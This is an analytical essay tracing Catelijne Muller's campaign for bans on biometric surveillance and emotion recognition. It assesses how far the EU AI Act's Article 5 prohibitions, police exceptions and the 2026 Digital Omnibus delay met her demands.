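In *Biometrics AI Explained* (2023), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, praised the aim of preventing mass surveillance but called the complete bans on live identification in public and on biometric categorisation "unnecessarily broad". It warned that people might lose harmless products such as voice-controlled smart home devices.

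A living room is an odd example to use against a ban on identification in publicly accessible spaces, but it works better against Muller's version, which also covered private ones. She would allow a speaker to check for its owner's voice, because that is verification. Working out which member of the family is talking is one-to-many identification, which her 2023 brief does not clearly exempt, even though few people would call it surveillance, let alone mass surveillance.

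### From the hearings to the December 2023 deal

On 21 March 2022, Muller and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark spoke at a hearing of the two committees leading Parliament's work on the law. According to ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*, she went through the wording of the biometric ban to show how much it would still allow. She also warned of an "Internet-of-Minds" in which AI constantly assesses, nudges and deceives people.

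In Berlin that September she began with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. She said an AI system had wrongly classed tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters and the government had fallen. The scandal showed what can happen when the state lets software sort people, though it didn't involve biometrics. She then repeated her objection that the proposed ban left categorisation and emotion recognition legal.

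The member states moved in the opposite direction in December 2022, when the Council agreed a position that would let the police use biometric identification in public when strictly necessary. Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* reports that the Council extended the permitted uses to cover threats to critical infrastructure and to people's health, and all offences carrying a sentence of at least five years. It also left border control areas out of the definition of publicly accessible spaces. According to EDRi, Germany dissented, and Austria reportedly did too. Ten months before Muller testified in Berlin, Germany's governing parties had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public, so her testimony is unlikely to explain the German dissent.

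Parliament came much closer to the campaigners' position. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that banned everyone from using live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions. Police could search recorded footage only with a judge's authorisation and in connection with a specific serious crime. The text also banned categorisation by sensitive characteristics, social scoring by companies, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education.

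Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification and accepted exceptions for the police. The final ban on emotion recognition covered only workplaces and education.

### How much influence did she have?

In its press release *AI Act approved* (2024), ALLAI says it played "a significant role" in advising Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the law. The subjects it lists include biometric recognition. Muller certainly had contact with him, since the programme for the EESC's *AI stakeholder summit 2021* (2021) lists them on the same panel that November. But a shared panel doesn't show that he took her advice, and the claim about her role comes from ALLAI itself.

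Both lead members announced their support for a ban in May 2022. Reclaim Your Face counted this support among the results of its meetings, its opinion articles and an open letter from 53 organisations. Like ALLAI's rival claim, this is an advocate's account of its own success. Benifei had heard the same demand from the data protection authorities, whose view had official standing, so he could have reached his position without either ALLAI or the campaign.

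Parliament did not adopt Muller's most distinctive demand on biometrics, which was to cover private spaces. It limited its ban on remote identification to public ones. According to EESC coverage of the 2021 summit, even the Committee's president, Christa Schweng, had presented its demand there as a ban on biometric identification "in public spaces". Parliament also left out Muller's relevance test for social scoring and kept the Commission's focus on how people were treated because of their score.

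The ban on emotion recognition at work is the part of the Act most likely to reflect Muller's influence. The EESC had singled out workplaces in July 2020, almost a year before the data protection authorities' opinion, and the workplace ban survived the final negotiations. But EDRi and the authorities later wanted to ban emotion recognition almost everywhere, including at work, so the match at most suggests that she had an influence.

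## The AI Act measured against her demands (2024–2026)

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission had proposed four prohibited practices. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that lawmakers added biometric categorisation, facial recognition databases, emotion recognition and the prediction of individuals' crimes, bringing the total to eight. These additions brought the list closer to Muller's, but most of the bans cover only part of what she, ALLAI or the EESC had asked for.

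| Demand | The Act as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban social scoring by companies too (EESC) | Article 5(1)(c) covers them | Met |
| Judge a score by whether its data are relevant (EESC, ALLAI) | Article 5(1)(c) looks at how people are treated | Partly met |
| Ban emotion recognition, except some health uses (EESC) | Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education | Partly met |
| Ban categorisation on every Article 21 ground (EESC) | Article 5(1)(g) lists six traits | Partly met |
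| Ban identification in public and private spaces (EESC) | Article 5(1)(h) bans live police use in public, with exceptions | Partly met for police, not met for others |
| Ban inferring traits and behaviour from biometrics (EESC, Muller) | No general ban | Not met |
| Ban manipulation that harms rights or democracy (EESC) | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) require significant harm to people | Partly met |
| No exemption for national security (Muller and Schöppl) | Article 2(3) exempts it | Not met |
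| Ban certain hiring and dismissal decisions by AI (ALLAI) | High-risk | Not met |

Lawmakers also closed a gap that Muller had found in 2020. Under Article 3(34), biometric data no longer have to allow unique identification, so the Act can cover software that estimates age from a coarse image if the image is still personal data.

### Social scoring

Under the Act, a score is illegal if it leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. The EESC wanted the test to be whether the information in the score was relevant, but the Act's test depends on where the information came from and how the person is treated as a result.

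The EESC's test and the Act usually lead to the same result. A landlord who rejects tenants because of a score built from social media gossip fails both. The results can differ if a bank marks someone down for paying rent late. Late rent is relevant to repaying a loan, so the EESC's test would probably allow this, while under the Act it depends on whether renting and borrowing count as unrelated contexts. If the bank marks down customers who complain a lot, the data come from a related context but have little to do with repayment. The Act would prohibit this only if the treatment is "unjustified", and courts will have to decide how much that word covers.

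The Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarises them in *Prohibited practices*, where one example of illegal scoring is a welfare agency that estimates the risk of benefit fraud from unrelated data such as ethnic origin. This resembles the Dutch benefits scandal that Muller described in Berlin. She and Schöppl had wanted to ban all prediction of benefit fraud, but the Act probably still allows it if the agency uses only relevant records.

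### Emotions at work and elsewhere

Under the guidelines, a call centre clearly violates the ban if it uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban applies only to workplaces and educational institutions, so the company may still analyse the customer's voice on the same call. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition "dubious and risky" and mentioned its use in customer service, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025).

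The ban has limits even at work. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly and includes intentions, but excludes physical states such as fatigue, so a haulage company may use a camera to spot drowsy drivers. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits an employer from using software to detect whether an employee sounds nervous, but it does not cover personality traits, such as whether the employee sounds like a leader. Muller thought there was no good evidence for inferring personality either.

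Lawmakers accepted her scientific argument. Recital 44 of the Act expresses "serious concerns" about the basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That is a reason to distrust the technology everywhere, but the ban covers only work and education. The recital justifies this limit by citing the imbalance of power in those settings, yet an asylum seeker facing a border guard has even less power than an office worker facing a manager. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* blames member states for the removal of Parliament's bans in policing and border control.

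Access Now, a digital rights group, also criticised the exception for medical or safety reasons, which is wider than the health exception the EESC had proposed. The group warned that schools or employers could use it to justify "aggression detection" systems, some of which label images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. Access Now wrote this before the final text was public, but the exception remained, and Article 5 does not define "safety reasons".

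### A closed list of traits

The ban on categorisation covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 21 of the Charter, which the EESC wanted to use, has an open-ended list that also includes sex, age, disability and language, but it does not name trade union membership or sex life.

The Act therefore allows an advertising display to choose adverts by the viewer's age or gender, but bans a social media platform from guessing users' sexual orientation from their photos to target adverts. Its shorter list avoids a problem in the EESC's version, since a shop can still use a face scan to check whether someone looks old enough to buy alcohol. But the list leaves out disability, which is hard to defend if the aim is to prevent discrimination. The Act also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired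 biometric data, including by the police.

### Identification

The police ban is narrower than Muller wanted but stricter than the Commission's draft. Police may use live biometric identification to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, whereas the draft covered potential victims of crime in general. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. For suspects, lawmakers cut the list from 32 kinds of crime to 16, dropping fraud and product piracy, and required the crime to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three.

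Before police can use any of these exceptions, several things have to happen:

1. The member state passes a law that allows the use and says for which purposes and crimes.
2. The police assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later.
3. A judge or independent authority approves each use and limits its duration, its area and the people sought. In an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything.
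4. The police notify the national data protection and market surveillance authorities, which report to the Commission every year.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and a match alone cannot justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This partly addresses the data protection authorities' fear that there would always be enough suspects to keep the cameras on. A judge can now refuse an open-ended search. But the cameras still scan everyone who walks past, so the Act does not resolve Muller's objection to being watched.

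The rules for searching recordings are much weaker. Article 26(10) bars the police from untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and requires them to get approval when they search for a known suspect. A later Bundestag paper notes that they need no approval, even afterwards, to identify a suspect for the first time, and calls the line between live and later identification unclear. The Act counts identification after "limited short delays" as live, to stop the police from evading the ban by waiting, but does not define how long these delays can be.

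In a comment reprinted in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, Daniel Leufer of Access Now explained why searches of stored footage matter. A live system finds someone at a railway station, while a search of stored footage can reveal that the same person also went to a bank and a supermarket the day before. Searches of stored footage, which the Act regulates more lightly, can therefore expose more of a person's life.

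The identification ban does not cover private companies. Guards in the shopping centre may still compare every visitor's face with pictures of banned people if they can satisfy the GDPR. The centre may also use its screens to estimate ages and its cameras to infer shoppers' moods, provided it tells people. The staff door may work as before. The main change is that the centre must not use the cameras to infer the cashiers' moods.

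Two of the new bans fall outside the main list of demands. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, even if people posted the photos themselves. The Bundestag paper cites an expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch which found that police cannot practicably match faces against images from the internet without first building such a database, so the ban makes some identification harder. Police can still use databases they hold lawfully.

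The other, Article 5(1)(d), bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. This partly meets the EESC's earlier objection to software that treats people as suspects because of their address or relatives. Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, criticised the December 2023 deal because it left police free to predict crime by location.

### Muller's verdict and the campaigners'

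Muller welcomed the law when ministers adopted it on 21 May 2024. In ALLAI's press release she praised its "hybrid nature", meaning that it combines the protection of fundamental rights with detailed product rules. She said she was "honoured and proud" to have been involved. She told those who found the requirements technically impossible to "try harder", arguing that engineers who couldn't fit brakes to a car would not have left them out.

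ALLAI added that the Act still left "ample need for ethical reflection" and urged "all parties", including the companies that buy these systems, to keep asking question zero. In 2020 Muller had put that question to governments, which could answer it with a ban. A shopping centre may decide against mood-reading cameras, but the law does not require it to consider the question.

The press release lists live recognition by or for the police among the prohibited practices without mentioning the exceptions, which is surprising because the organisation had examined that clause closely. The organisation also expected the bans to apply by the end of 2024, a smaller error because the date depended on when the EU published the law.

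Campaigners had been much less pleased with the December 2023 deal. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska said it was "hard to be excited" about a law that had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. Access Now called the ban, with its three exceptions, a "guidebook" for using the technology. Amnesty International's Mher Hakobyan criticised the law for not stopping European companies from exporting systems that are illegal in the EU. Some in Parliament also objected to the police powers. The lawmaker Svenja Hahn called the final text "an attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*.

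"Legalise" is too strong, because the Act itself doesn't authorise any police force to use live recognition. Police may use it only where national law allows it, and countries may adopt stricter rules. Jakubowska's remark makes more sense as a prediction that a ready-made EU procedure will make such laws easier to pass.

Timing explains a little of the difference in tone. The campaigners were reacting to a deal whose text they had not seen, while Muller was reacting to a finished law. But that law kept the exceptions the campaigners disliked, so waiting for it would hardly have softened their criticism.

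What each side compared the deal with probably matters more. For EDRi it was a loss, because Parliament had voted six months earlier for a complete ban on live identification in public. Muller had spent years trying to amend the Commission's 2021 draft, and the deal improved on that. She was also judging the whole Act, most of which concerns the safety and quality of AI, whereas EDRi was judging the part on surveillance, where she had also won little of what she demanded. The campaigners did not reject everything in the Act, and AlgorithmWatch, for example, praised the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

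Because ALLAI took credit for the law, it also had a reason to present it as a success. None of this shows that Muller had dropped her demands, since a press release issued on the day of adoption is unlikely to list those that were not met.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most of the biometric uses it did not ban, including emotion recognition, remote identification and some categorisation, which are listed in Annex III. Less than a week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. It said that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

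The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Article 26(10). The AI Act's approval requirement for police searches of recordings and its prohibition on untargeted searches therefore take effect 16 months later. Data protection law for the police still applies.

A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Access Now, Amnesty and others, warns that this rewards companies for rushing products to market. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

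For now, a shop can use emotion recognition on its customers without facing a ban or the high-risk duties. But organisations must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The omnibus left that duty in place, so it has applied since August 2026. The GDPR also applies, and a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the Dutch lower house, described it as the main legal instrument for regulating facial recognition.

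The delay complicates Muller's earlier argument that the high-risk rules would give dubious products a seal of approval. The omnibus has postponed both the seal and the duties, but the products can stay on sale without them.

Her own committee was sympathetic to a delay. EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, a summary of the committee's opinion, recommends tying the high-risk deadlines to the availability of standards. The EESC (2026) adopted that opinion unanimously, but its rapporteur was Heiko Willems, not Muller. ALLAI was not among the 43 organisations that signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), though that is little evidence of what Muller thought. She appears to have made no widely reported statement on the delay or on how the bans are working.

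The omnibus also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Suppliers are liable if they design a system to produce such material, or if this is a foreseeable result and they have not taken reasonable precautions. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither ban was among the Committee's demands in 2021, although Muller had listed deepfakes among her possible red lines in 2020.

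EDRi and its partners accepted that the harms were real but thought the bans were rushed. Article 112 of the Act already provides for a regular review of the prohibited practices, with time to consult the people affected. They also noted that lawmakers had left emotion recognition legal in policing and migration. Still, the omnibus went from proposal to law in under eight months, so the list in Article 5 can grow quickly when enough governments and members of Parliament support this. Muller's remaining demands could be pursued through Article 112, but they do not yet have comparable political support.

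### National laws and enforcement

The bans also depend on enforcement. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But as late as March 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reported delays in naming the national authorities responsible for the Act.

In Belgium, Rosamunde Van Brakel argued for a public debate before facial recognition cameras become widespread. Van Brakel warned in *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces* that once a national law is in place, the police can install the infrastructure widely, even if they may switch it on only under certain conditions. The Act's limits on each search do not address this because they govern when the police use the cameras, not how many they install.

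Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament rushed through amendments that extended police facial recognition to minor offences and peaceful assemblies, including Budapest Pride. EDRi and other groups object to the amendments in *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, a statement reposted by Pam (2025). If the police identify marchers live, the groups have a strong case, because minor offences do not meet the four-year threshold and attending a march is not a crime on the EU's list.

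The case against the police under the AI Act is much weaker if they search the recordings later. Article 5 does not cover later identification, and the rule against untargeted searches does not apply until December 2027. Someone deciding whether to go to Pride loses what Muller called group anonymity either way, so a later search is little better for them than a live one.
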